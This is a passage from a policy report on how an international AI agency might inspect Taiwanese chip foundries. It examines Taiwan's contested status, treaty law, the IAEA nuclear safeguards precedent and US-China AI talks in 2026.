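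Company delegates would be more useful to an AI agency than individual scientists, because TSMC knows what its plants make and who buys it. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, has long admitted companies to its technical work. It generally asks for approval from the company's home government, which for a Taiwanese firm would presumably mean Beijing. An AI agency with the same rule would give Beijing a veto over TSMC's participation. To avoid this, the agency could admit TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, an American company that could apply with Washington's support. It could also ask chipmakers to send delegates through an international industry association.

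Beijing would probably object least to Taiwanese experts and companies taking part, especially if it could approve the names, as it could under its 2005 memorandum with the WHO. Without that power, it could still pressure TSMC, which has a plant in Nanjing and customers in mainland China.

Taipei would have stronger reasons to object, because a company delegate would be discussing limits on Taiwan's most important industry while Taiwan's elected government was excluded. Washington might welcome TSMC's technical advice but would also want to deal with the officials who license Taiwan's exports. A company can open its records to inspectors, but only the government in Taipei can give them legal immunity in Taiwan or punish another firm there for smuggling chips.

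### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Taiwan is already an outside participant in Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said at the time that the group aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and was not meant to isolate anyone. China is not a member and has no vote on who joins.

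Taiwan attended the group's summit in Washington in June 2026 without having signed its founding declaration. The State Department told CNA that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing plays a key part in the AI revolution. In late November Taiwan was still taking part as a non-signatory, according to *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica*, a report by the Philippine news site Philstar.com.

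On 15 November, four days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the State Department announced another document, the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan was not among the ten signers, which were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They called for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions, and agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Their definition of sensitive technology includes the materials, components and knowledge used to make it, which would cover most of TSMC's work.

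There seems to be no public explanation for this. The San Francisco list alone is weak evidence that the others shut Taiwan out, because the Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April, is not on it either. The fact that Taiwan has attended the group's meetings but has not signed its founding declaration is stronger evidence. The Trump–Xi meeting may have made Washington more cautious in November, but it cannot explain why Taiwan had not signed by June.

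The most likely explanation is the signers' own policies towards China. All ten have diplomatic relations with Beijing and none has them with Taipei, so a joint signature could look like official dealings with a government they do not recognise. They sit alongside Taiwan at the WTO, but under a name for Taiwan that was settled long ago, and Pax Silica would need to agree on one. There is a precedent from 2022, when the United States left Taiwan out of its Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. Analysts widely attributed this to other members' fear of Beijing's reaction. Days later, Washington opened separate trade talks with Taipei through the two sides' unofficial offices. Taipei may likewise have been content to work with Washington separately this time.

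If this explanation is right, Beijing can affect Taiwan's status even in a group where China has no seat or veto. Governments that want good relations with China consider its likely reaction before they draft anything. This pressure would be stronger on an AI agency than on Pax Silica, because only the agency would need China as a member.

Leaving Taiwan out of the declaration did not win Beijing's approval, however. Asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines. VOA's account of her answer does not mention Taiwan. She objected to a group that excludes China, and would probably have objected in much the same way if Taiwan had signed.

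Taiwanese companies can take part in Pax Silica projects even though their government has not signed. The Philippine finance secretary said in July that Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, was likely to be the main tenant of the group's first planned industrial site, north of Manila. The head of a Taiwanese business chamber in the Philippines told Philstar.com that other Taiwanese companies are waiting for firm American commitments. He also listed power, labour, transport and regulation among their concerns, but not Taiwan's status.

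Pax Silica's arrangement works for a supply chain group because companies invest when they expect a profit, whether or not their government has signed anything. An inspection agency would need a promise that TSMC will keep accurate records and let inspectors in, which a non-signatory has not given. If an AI agency copied that arrangement, Taipei would have to make the promise in a separate document, as it did to the IAEA in 1969 and 1971.

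## Whose permission and whose law would govern inspections in Taiwan?

If China joined an AI agency, Beijing would probably claim that its signature covered TSMC's plants in Taiwan, but only Taipei could let inspectors into them. Treaty law's default rule on which territory a signature covers works well when a government controls all the territory it claims, but Beijing does not control Taiwan.

### What Beijing's signature would cover

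The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how states make and interpret treaties. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless a different intention appears from the treaty or is otherwise established. The official British text is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980).

Article 29 does not define a party's territory. Beijing would read an AI treaty with no territorial clause as covering Taiwan, but Taipei would not. China's foreign ministry repeated its claim to "full sovereignty over Taiwan" in August 2025, China Daily reported.

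Beijing's reading would also give it duties it could not carry out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party must allow and help with inspections of relevant sites "within its territory", according to a briefing for the Hong Kong Legislative Council. If an AI treaty had the same rule and covered Taiwan, Beijing would fail to comply the first time the agency asked to inspect a foundry there. Taipei would not consider itself bound to help, because under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty obligation binds an outside state only if that state accepts it in writing.

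Beijing has mostly left this problem unresolved under the chemical convention. Around 2011, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it would "actively seek a proper solution" for applying the convention to Taiwan under the one-China principle. The ministry's current page, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), still has a heading on Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but the text below covers only Hong Kong and Macao. China had received 710 chemical inspections by March 2025, so it clearly does not object to inspectors as such.

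An AI treaty could avoid the problem by using the exception in Article 29. Its drafters could require each party to open the chip plants "under its control", which would exclude Taiwan's foundries from Beijing's obligations without mentioning Taiwan. They could also copy the arrangement under which Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004. It suspends EU law in the north of the island, which the Cypriot government claims but does not control. Beijing would probably prefer the "under its control" wording, because the Cyprus arrangement would require it to say publicly that it does not control Taiwan.

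Beijing might still attach a statement that the treaty applies to Taiwan. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, such a statement can affect how the treaty is interpreted if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty, so Washington would have good reason to object in writing. If the statement tried to change Beijing's own obligations, it would count as a reservation. Under Article 20, a reservation to the agency's founding treaty would normally need the agency's acceptance, so the agency's first vote could be about Taiwan.

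### One inspection, from request to report

Suppose the agency finds that a TSMC plant in Tainan has bought more material than it would need for its declared output of AI wafers. The agency decides to send four inspectors.

The AI agency would first have to choose where to send notice of an inspection. China handles chemical weapons inspections through an office in its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Hong Kong and Macao submit their declarations through the central government. If the agency followed this model, notice of an inspection at a TSMC plant in Tainan would go to Beijing, and Taipei would refuse to act on anything Beijing forwarded. If the agency wrote to Taipei as a government, Beijing would protest. The agency could instead write to TSMC and to the Taiwanese office that licenses chip exports, without describing that office's status, and tell all members about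 the visit afterwards.

Inspectors would need permission to enter Taiwan, which only Taipei can give. Beijing might insist that the agency ask for its approval too. If each visit needed that approval, Beijing could stop inspections as easily as it stopped Taiwan's invitations to the World Health Assembly.

The inspectors' nationality would probably cause more trouble than their visas. *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), a secret cable from the American Institute in Taiwan released by WikiLeaks, offers some evidence of Taipei's position. When American diplomats asked about inspections modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Taiwanese officials said they could not accept any that involved officials from China. They were open to inspectors from Australia, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, even at military sites, but said the idea would need approval at the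 highest levels.

Taipei would have at least as much reason to refuse Chinese inspectors today. According to USCC, Taiwan charged 64 people with spying for China in 2024, up from six in 2020. But Beijing is unlikely to trust a count made entirely by Americans and their allies. The agency could use inspectors from countries that both sides accept, and Chinese experts could help design and test the counting instruments before anyone installed them in Taiwan. Under IAEA practice, a government can turn down individual inspectors. An AI agency could adopt the same rule for everyone, so Beijing could refuse American inspectors at its own plants.

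Data would need similar limits. Beijing would need to know how many AI chips left the foundry and where they went, but managed access could keep the detailed production records there. Inspectors would take away only totals and a note of any discrepancy. The trilateral safeguards agreement has the IAEA send its inventories to Taipei and Washington every year but gives Beijing no right to them. Beijing would want more access from an AI agency, because the United States buys many of the chips.

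Finally, the agency would have to list the site under some name. The IAEA files the trilateral agreement under "China" on its website. An AI agency could list plants by operator and city, as in "TSMC, Tainan", to avoid a country heading. This would be easier for chips than for nuclear material, because a few companies own nearly all the relevant chip plants.

### The laws that already apply to the foundries

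TSMC already needs government permission for some of what it sells. Taiwan belongs to none of the international export control groups, but it keeps a list of "strategic high-tech commodities" based on their guidelines. In June 2025, it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply. That September, it announced that chip shipments to South Africa would need approval, after South Africa gave in to Chinese pressure to move Taiwan's office out of the capital. USCC calls this Taiwan's first use of chip controls against Chinese coercion.

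The South African case might worry Beijing, because an agency that used Taipei's export licences to track chips would depend on a system Taipei has also used in a dispute over its own status. A treaty could require Taipei to keep the two uses separate, for instance by reporting every licensing decision, including refusals, to the agency.

Taiwan's controls also have gaps. In a chapter of *Taiwan in the Hidden War*, edited by Chen and Swanström (2026), Min-yen Chiang of the Taiwanese think tank DSET writes that the government's list of controlled goods does not include AI chips. He adds that Taiwanese companies that build cleanrooms or supply chemicals for chip plants in China fall outside both Taiwanese and American restrictions.

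The United States restricts TSMC's sales through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can need an American licence before it goes to particular buyers or countries. TSMC depends on American technology, so Washington can control many of its sales without an agreement with Taipei. But the rule gives American officials no general right to enter TSMC's plants.

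Chiang describes how the American rule failed in the case of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reports suggest Huawei obtained more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) from TSMC through a hidden network and used them in its Ascend 910B AI chips. Sophgo was not on the American list of restricted companies at the time, so TSMC could legally supply it. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, and TSMC reported the suspicious order. An agency that tracked each die to a declared data centre might have noticed much earlier that these dies had not arrived.

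Trade-secret and export-control laws would affect the inspectors. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has punished obtaining or passing on secrets about core technologies for mainland China or another foreign power with five to twelve years in prison. These technologies include chip production at 14 nanometres and below. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. An inspector who reported production details to an agency with Chinese staff could therefore create legal problems in both Taiwan and the United States.

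Taipei would probably have to pass a law giving inspectors immunity for their official work while keeping penalties for leaks. The DPP governs, but the KMT controls the legislature, and the USCC expects the government to remain divided until the 2028 elections. The KMT might welcome an arrangement that lowers tension with Beijing, but neither party could easily defend opening TSMC to foreign inspectors.

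Beijing's law has little practical force in a Taiwanese plant, but its view of the island's status could still create a loophole. In the 2007 cable, American diplomats reported that Chinese companies were shipping Schedule 2 chemicals to Taiwan despite the chemical convention's ban on such exports. Beijing called the shipments "internal transfers" rather than exports. Taiwan's customs recorded about $5 million worth between January 2004 and October 2006. Chinese suppliers of less restricted chemicals accepted certificates from private Taiwanese industry associations instead of official ones. The diplomats noted that Beijing had no way to inspect the buyers.

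The same argument could apply to chips going the other way. If an AI treaty regulated only exports, Beijing could say that a shipment from Tainan to Shenzhen never left China and did not need reporting. The treaty should therefore cover every movement of AI chips between sites, whether or not they cross a border.

### If inspectors find a violation

Suppose the inspectors in Tainan confirm that 200 AI wafers are missing, enough for about 10,000 chips. TSMC would have to explain the loss, and only the government in Taipei could search offices or prosecute anyone in Taiwan. But if the treaty covered Taiwan as part of China, the agency would formally have to hold Beijing responsible.

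If the agency sent Beijing a report of a violation at a plant in "Taiwan, China", Beijing could say that separatist authorities were preventing China from meeting its international obligations, and demand that its own officials take over supervision of the plant. It might even use the report to justify stopping cargo to or from Taiwan, presenting this as law enforcement. This is speculation, but Beijing cites international documents to support its claim to Taiwan, and it could cite the report in the same way. In December 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited the UN Secretariat's legal opinion that Taiwan is a province of China.

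Referring the case to the UN Security Council would make this worse. Beijing could veto any action it disliked, including a resolution that treated Taipei as a responsible government, and the United States could veto any action against Taiwan. The Council could still discuss the case, because no member can veto putting it on the agenda. Taipei would have no seat from which to answer the accusation, while Beijing could repeat its claim to the island and cite an inspection report as evidence.

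Beijing has sometimes opposed bodies that assign blame. In *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), the foreign ministry objects to the OPCW team set up to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria, on the grounds that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not provide for such a team. China voted against the 2018 decision that led to the team, and then against the OPCW's budget five years in a row because it funded the team's work. This record would make it somewhat awkward for Beijing to demand that an AI agency name a culprit in Taiwan, but governments often treat friends and opponents differently.

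An AI agency would do better to keep its findings technical. Its inspectors could report how many wafers were missing from a plant without saying which government was responsible. The agency's response could also apply to the plant rather than the country. For a small discrepancy, inspectors could take more samples or hold one customer's orders until someone explained the loss. For a serious breach, the agency could remove the plant from its list of approved suppliers, and declared data centres could no longer install new chips from that plant.

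That last penalty would hurt TSMC badly, but removing a major Taiwanese plant from the list could also leave much of the world short of AI chips. Members would therefore be tempted to overlook a violation, and enforcement would have to rely mostly on the smaller penalties.

### A trilateral agreement for chips

The existing nuclear agreement would be a good starting point for a new agreement among the AI agency, Taipei and Washington. The clauses below come from the IAEA's published text, and the chip versions are illustrative.

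| Sections | Nuclear agreement | Possible version for foundries |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Taipei and Washington promise not to put listed items to military use | Both promise that no AI chip will leave a listed plant or change hands unrecorded |
| 9 and 11 | They report most transfers within two weeks of arrival, and small shipments of raw nuclear material every three months | The foundry reports each shipment electronically, and small batches of test chips every three months |
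| 10 | The inventory covers nuclear items, the facilities holding them and exempt material | The inventory covers AI wafers and chips, the plants handling them and certified scrap |
| 12 | New plutonium is under safeguards from the moment of production | Each AI wafer is covered from the start of processing, even if nobody has reported it |
| 15 | Listed items may go to other countries only under IAEA safeguards or an accepted equivalent | AI chips may go only to sites that the agency monitors, or whose monitoring it accepts |
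| 16 | Listed items may move to a new facility only after the IAEA accepts it | New fabrication and packaging plants need approval before they handle AI wafers |
| 24–25 | Inspectors follow IAEA rules and have legal immunities | The same, with agreed nationalities and criminal penalties for leaks |
| 27 | Each party pays its own costs, and the IAEA refunds special expenses it has requested in writing | The agency also pays for production lost in unscheduled stops |
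| 29 | Arbitrators settle disputes, and the president of the International Court of Justice fills empty places on the panel | The same, but a body outside the UN fills the empty places |
| 33 | Any party may leave on six months' notice, but safeguards on plutonium continue | Any party may leave on two years' notice, but monitoring of existing chips continues |

The promise of no military use would have to change because armed forces use AI chips legally, and Washington would never give up the chips. A promise to keep complete records is more modest and easier to check.

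Section 15 is probably the most valuable clause for an AI agency. It would bar a foundry from shipping chips to any buyer who refused monitoring, so the agency could track chips after they left the factory as well as count them there. The rule would apply equally to data centres in Texas and Shenzhen. Washington might dislike this as much as Beijing would, and TSMC would lose customers in countries that stayed outside the system.

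The American fallback rights in Section 6 have no direct equivalent for chips, because Washington has no inspection rights at TSMC to suspend. Taipei could grant Washington inspection rights that would take effect only if the agency stopped inspecting. Beijing would then have the same reason as in the nuclear case not to force the agency out.

The arbitration clause needs a different appointing authority because the president of the International Court of Justice, a UN body, might refuse to name an arbitrator at Taipei's request. The notice period matters because the hypothetical plant described earlier makes about a million good AI chips a month, and all of its new output would go uncounted once the agreement ended. Six months is little time for other governments to prepare for that.

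### Would Beijing accept a new agreement?

One objection is that Beijing tolerated nuclear inspections because it inherited them, and would refuse similar inspections if they were new. A lot of evidence supports this. Beijing regularly rejects Taipei's power to make treaties. *Reservations and Declarations* records that when Beijing ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, it called Taipei's 1967 signature "illegal and null and void". Beijing had no chemical inspections to inherit, and a Chinese official told the Americans that it was open to pragmatic solutions there. But according to the 2007 cable, Beijing wanted Taiwan to accept the one-China principle first and blocked efforts to find a formula acceptable to both sides.

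The best evidence that Beijing might accept AI inspections in Taiwan is that it did not stop the 1998 exchange of letters on wider IAEA access. But the letters show only that Beijing can tolerate the extension of an existing arrangement, and an AI agency would need a new one.

Supporters of a new agreement could reply that the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart could sign it instead of governments, as they did for nuclear cooperation. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements that states make with other subjects of international law. This allows for binding agreements that avoid the question of Taiwan's statehood, though a deal between unofficial offices is not necessarily a treaty.

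Beijing has used unofficial signatures itself. In 2011, while the KMT governed Taiwan, semi-official bodies from the two sides signed an agreement on nuclear power safety that provided for exchanges of information and notice of accidents. Beijing stopped using that channel in 2016, after the DPP returned to power, so the channel too has depended on who governs in Taipei.

Even with unofficial signatures, the AI agency would have to sign too, and Beijing could block this if it were a founding member with a veto. Governments could try to follow the order of events in the nuclear case by having Taipei and Washington sign with a temporary technical body before China joined. But Beijing would see what they were doing and could demand that the agency cancel the agreement as a condition of joining.

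It would be better to ask for Beijing's consent once, in the founding treaty. A general clause could authorise the head of the agency to make inspection arrangements "with the operators of chip plants and the institutions that license them". The clause would not mention Taiwan, and no member could stop an arrangement without other members' votes. TSMC could then sign a contract with the agency, the unofficial offices could sign the political commitments, and Taipei could grant immunities through its own law. This would let Beijing say that it had allowed inspections on Chinese territory and still let Taipei say that it had invited the inspectors itself.

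Taipei might resent having the duties of a party to such an agreement without formally being one. Washington would have to accept monitoring of chips designed by American companies. Beijing would give up a chance to make Taiwan's cooperation depend on Chinese approval, as it does at the WHO. It would have little reason to do so unless it wanted the limits on AI, or its own access to the monitored chips, more than that power over Taiwan.

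## How much would Taiwan weigh in Beijing's decision?

Beijing has apparently never said publicly whether it would accept international inspectors at Taiwanese foundries under an AI agreement, and Chinese experts do not seem to have discussed the question either. Any estimate of Beijing's position has to draw on its separate statements on Taiwan's chips and on AI, and on how it handled the two subjects in its talks with Washington in autumn 2026.

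### What Beijing has said about Taiwan's chips

Chinese officials mostly mention Taiwan's chip foundries to complain that Taipei is giving them away. In February 2025, amid reports that TSMC might buy a stake in the American chipmaker Intel, Beijing said Taiwan was offering its chip industry to the United States as a "souvenir" in return for political support, according to The Edge Malaysia's *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US* (2025). That December, Taipei sent representatives to the first summit of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group. A spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, the cabinet body that handles relations with the island, accused Lai's government of "selling off Taiwan's advantageous industries" for foreign backing, according to the translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. Beijing could easily make the same complaint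 about foreign inspectors at TSMC, especially if Washington helped arrange their visits.

The closest thing to an invitation was a July commentary in the Global Times (2026), published after the Shanghai conference where China and its partners founded WAICO. It urged "the Taiwan region" to take part in the AI governance practices that the mainland advocates, and suggested that the island could become a key link in advanced computing infrastructure and "regulatory coordination". It also warned Taiwan against serving as an outpost of American efforts to contain China's technology.

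The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its commentaries do not state government policy or bind Chinese negotiators. But the paper cannot stray far from the party's position on Taiwan, so the commentary is fair evidence that the party does not object in principle to a Taiwanese role in AI governance. However, Taiwan would have a subordinate role, joining as a region of China in arrangements designed by Beijing. The commentary does not mention inspections or a seat in Taiwan's own name.

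Taipei has chosen other partners. According to *International AI Initiatives*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Taiwan became an observer in 2023 in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. In 2025 Taiwan signed three of the coalition's joint statements, including one on AI and human rights.

### The AI talks of autumn 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the year's first round of US-China AI talks in September, UDN reported. At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence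 dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November.

Bessent has described a modest agenda. He expected the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents and compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country as a likely example of an incident. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report such cases, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. None of this requires either government to know where the other's chips are.

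Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the written statements released after the meeting left this out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

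The published accounts of these agreements mention neither Taiwan nor chip inspections. The two governments still disagreed about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan as a separate subject. Xi said Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major disruptions, and Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not issued its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared, so this wording comes from Beijing.

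Trump reportedly said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, which is Washington's usual wording. Beijing wants the stronger statement that the United States *opposes* independence. Chinese officials had pressed for that wording around the September summit, and Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised Beijing's account of the meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*.

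Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council said Taiwan was at most a peripheral issue at the Shenzhen meeting, while Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that it was a key issue with a direct bearing on strategic stability. Taipei wanted to calm people at home, and Wu was speaking to a party newspaper, so neither judgement is strong evidence of how long the leaders spent on Taiwan.

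The issue of Taiwan may have stayed out of the AI talks partly because economic officials, Bessent and He, were in charge. UDN reports that their teams prepared the November round within the existing trade consultations. A treaty that sent inspectors to TSMC would cover both AI and Taiwan, so China's foreign ministry and Taiwan Affairs Office would probably want a say.

Taiwan's status could keep Beijing from joining an international AI agency, or it could require only careful wording from the treaty's drafters. Beijing could also use the issue to extract concessions on other matters, such as arms sales. Or Taiwan's status could matter less to Beijing than China's general dislike of intrusive inspections.

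### A bar to joining

The best evidence that Taiwan could keep Beijing out of an agency comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Beijing insisted on the one-China principle there and blocked a compromise on inspecting Taiwan. This is the closest parallel to an AI agency because the inspections, unlike the IAEA's, would have been new.

Chinese institutions also define AI safety to include sovereignty, according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026). The paper describes a safety test for AI models, developed by a think tank under China's industry ministry, that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. This suggests that Beijing would probably be careful about the wording of an AI treaty too.

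But the Chemical Weapons Convention is also evidence that Taiwan might not keep China out of an AI agency. China joined the convention despite the dispute over Taiwan, which kept inspectors off the island. Beijing might likewise join an AI agency and then block any arrangement for TSMC. China's membership would then do little to help an agency that relied on counting chips at Taiwanese foundries.

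### A price to be paid in wording

Beijing's acceptance of Taiwan under other names at the WTO and APEC suggests that a suitable name might be enough to settle the issue. Beijing also tolerated a smaller difference over naming in 2026. Trump insists on calling AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Two days later its spokesperson still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments therefore use different names for the same dialogue. No territory depended on the choice, so the episode shows only that Beijing can accept this kind of ambiguity when the stakes are low.

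Beijing has been pushing for less ambiguity about Taiwan. It wants Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, rather than that it "does not support" it. The current wording lets each government keep its own position, whereas "opposes" would commit Washington to a new one. If Beijing took the same approach to an AI treaty, it would ask for a sentence supporting its claim to the island and would not be satisfied with a neutral label for TSMC's plants.

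A compromise phrase could also do more harm to Taipei than to the drafters, because Beijing could later cite it in support of its claim to Taiwan, as it does with the UN Secretariat's terminology. Taipei would therefore have good reason to contest the wording even of a footnote.

### A lever for concessions

Beijing has halted talks on other issues because of disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022, it cancelled military talks with Washington and suspended talks on climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

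In an AI negotiation, Beijing could agree to the treaty in outline and then refuse to sign until Washington delayed an arms sale to Taiwan or said that it "opposes" Taiwan independence. Trump has given Beijing some reason to try this. An opinion article in Fair Observer says that he called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" and that he is expected to send Congress a new package worth $14 billion. Such a bargain would harm Taiwan most, and Taiwan would have no seat at the talks.

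This reading has several problems. In 2022 and 2024 Beijing was punishing Washington for things Washington had already done, which is different from demanding concessions in return for joining a treaty. The climate talks resumed within about three months, and the United States did not change its Taiwan policy to restart them. Washington also made no known concession on Taiwan in return for the AI agreements of 2026.

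Arms sales would also be awkward for an American president to trade. In 1982 Washington assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales, and Taiwan has strong support in Congress. A president could quietly delay an arms package, but a promise about sales written into an AI deal would probably cause a political fight at home.

Most importantly, Beijing can use its signature to win concessions only if Washington wants an agency, and at present Washington does not. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A serious AI accident could change this, but it would probably frighten Beijing too. If China wanted limits on American AI for its own safety, holding out for concessions on Taiwan would delay those limits.

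### Secondary to a dislike of inspections

Beijing might be unwilling to accept intrusive inspections even if Taiwan had no chip industry. An agency that counted wafers in Tainan would also have to count them at the Chinese plants that make Huawei's chips. Its inspectors would learn how many AI chips China can make and how many of them work, which American officials want to know when they set export controls. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Inspections would replace his guess with figures that Beijing may not want Washington to have.

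Limits on AI could also keep China in second place. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

Beijing's proposals do not include inspectors. WAICO has none, and the foreign ministry's call for the UN to play a central role in AI governance does not specify who would verify compliance. In an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at a leading Chinese state think tank, suggested that the two countries warn each other of incidents and agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour. Li also wanted cooperation on research and technical standards, and said that responsible states should not use core technology as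 a bargaining chip or block the global AI supply chain. The article does not mention inspections or Taiwan.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. No government has formally offered Beijing an AI treaty with inspections, so Beijing has not had to accept or refuse one. Washington has not asked for inspectors either, and it was as responsible as Beijing for leaving checks out of the military understanding. China also accepts regular chemical inspections, although chemical plants matter much less to its rivalry with the United States than chip plants do. Its nuclear agreement, which covers only the facilities it chooses to offer, may be a better guide to what it would accept for chips.

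### What Beijing could learn from counts in Taiwan

Beijing would also gain something from having inspectors at TSMC. American data centres use a large share of the AI chips made in Taiwan, so a count of the island's output would reveal much more about the United States than about China. If the agency also shared where the chips went, Beijing could learn, before the chips were in use, which companies were building up their computing power.

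A monthly count of chips would not tell Beijing much about the overall size of American AI, because analysts can already estimate the total from company accounts. Knowing where the chips go would be more useful, especially for those that companies do not discuss in public, such as chips bought for the US military. A reliable count would also help reassure Beijing that Washington was not secretly breaking the treaty's limits. No Chinese official is known to have asked for such figures, so Beijing's interest in them is an inference.

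The same records would also disadvantage China. Tracking every new chip from the factory would make smuggling much harder, and a treaty that also covered existing chips would force Chinese companies to declare their smuggled chips or hide them. The records would also help Washington find Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

These disadvantages should shrink as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, as they try to build up a domestic supply. If China hardly used Taiwanese chips, it would lose little from a count in Taiwan and still learn a lot about the United States. But the agency would then have to focus more on mainland plants, where Beijing has the most to hide. Beijing would most like an agency that inspected TSMC thoroughly and Chinese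 chipmakers lightly, but Washington would not accept that.

### How Beijing might answer a draft statute

Suppose the United States showed Beijing a draft statute that provided for inspections at every plant that makes AI chips. The draft does not mention Taiwan, and it lets the agency make arrangements with plant operators and the institutions that license them. Beijing's answer would depend on its priorities.

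| If Taiwan's status is mainly ... | Beijing would probably ... | It might sign if ... |
|---|---|---|
| A bar to joining | Refuse to discuss the draft until it treated Taiwan as part of China | Taipei accepted the one-China principle, or inspectors went to TSMC only with Beijing's approval |
| A price in wording | Propose changes to names, footnotes and the licensing clause, and negotiate normally on the rest | The text implied nothing about Taiwan's sovereignty, or used a name Beijing liked |
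| A lever | Call the draft a good basis for talks, then raise arms sales or the word "opposes" with the president | Washington made a concession outside the treaty |
| Secondary to inspections | Object to inspectors' access and data collection on the mainland, perhaps after a protest about Taiwan | Inspections became lighter everywhere, or the information about American chips seemed worth the exposure |

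Beijing objects to almost any text that might imply a separate status for Taiwan, so an initial protest would be consistent with every row of the table. Beijing could also use Taiwan as a convenient excuse, blaming a refusal on sovereignty without admitting that it had secrets to protect. Its detailed amendments would be more informative. If Chinese negotiators spent weeks on the names of plants but accepted the inspection schedule, Taiwan would be the main obstacle. If they agreed on the names quickly and then tried to cut the number of visits to mainland plants, the main obstacle would be the inspections.

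Different parts of the Chinese government may also want different things. The Taiwan Affairs Office might treat the clause as a matter of principle, while the industry ministry might worry about its chipmakers and Xi might want a concession from Trump. Xi could overrule the others, so the result is hard to predict from any ministry's usual position.

An absolute bar on Chinese membership seems the least likely of these readings on current evidence, since Beijing joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the WTO while Taiwan's status was unresolved. Beijing's general reluctance to accept inspections and Washington's opposition to global governance probably matter more today, because they could stop an agency before anyone had to draft a clause about TSMC. Taiwan would become more important if both governments wanted verified limits on AI. Beijing would then have a reason to settle for careful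 wording on Taiwan's status, but its signature would also be more valuable, so it might ask for a concession on Taiwan in return.

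## Could an agency work without inspecting Taiwan's foundries?

If negotiators cannot agree on a clause about TSMC's plants, they could leave it out and check AI chips somewhere else. They could count the chips after they leave Taiwan, track the machines and memory used to make them, or compare company records. They could also rely on private auditors, or let the United States and China inspect only each other. Each design would keep international officials out of Taiwanese foundries but give the agency less information. How much the missing information matters depends on how strict the treaty's limits are.

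### Counting chips at customs and in data centres

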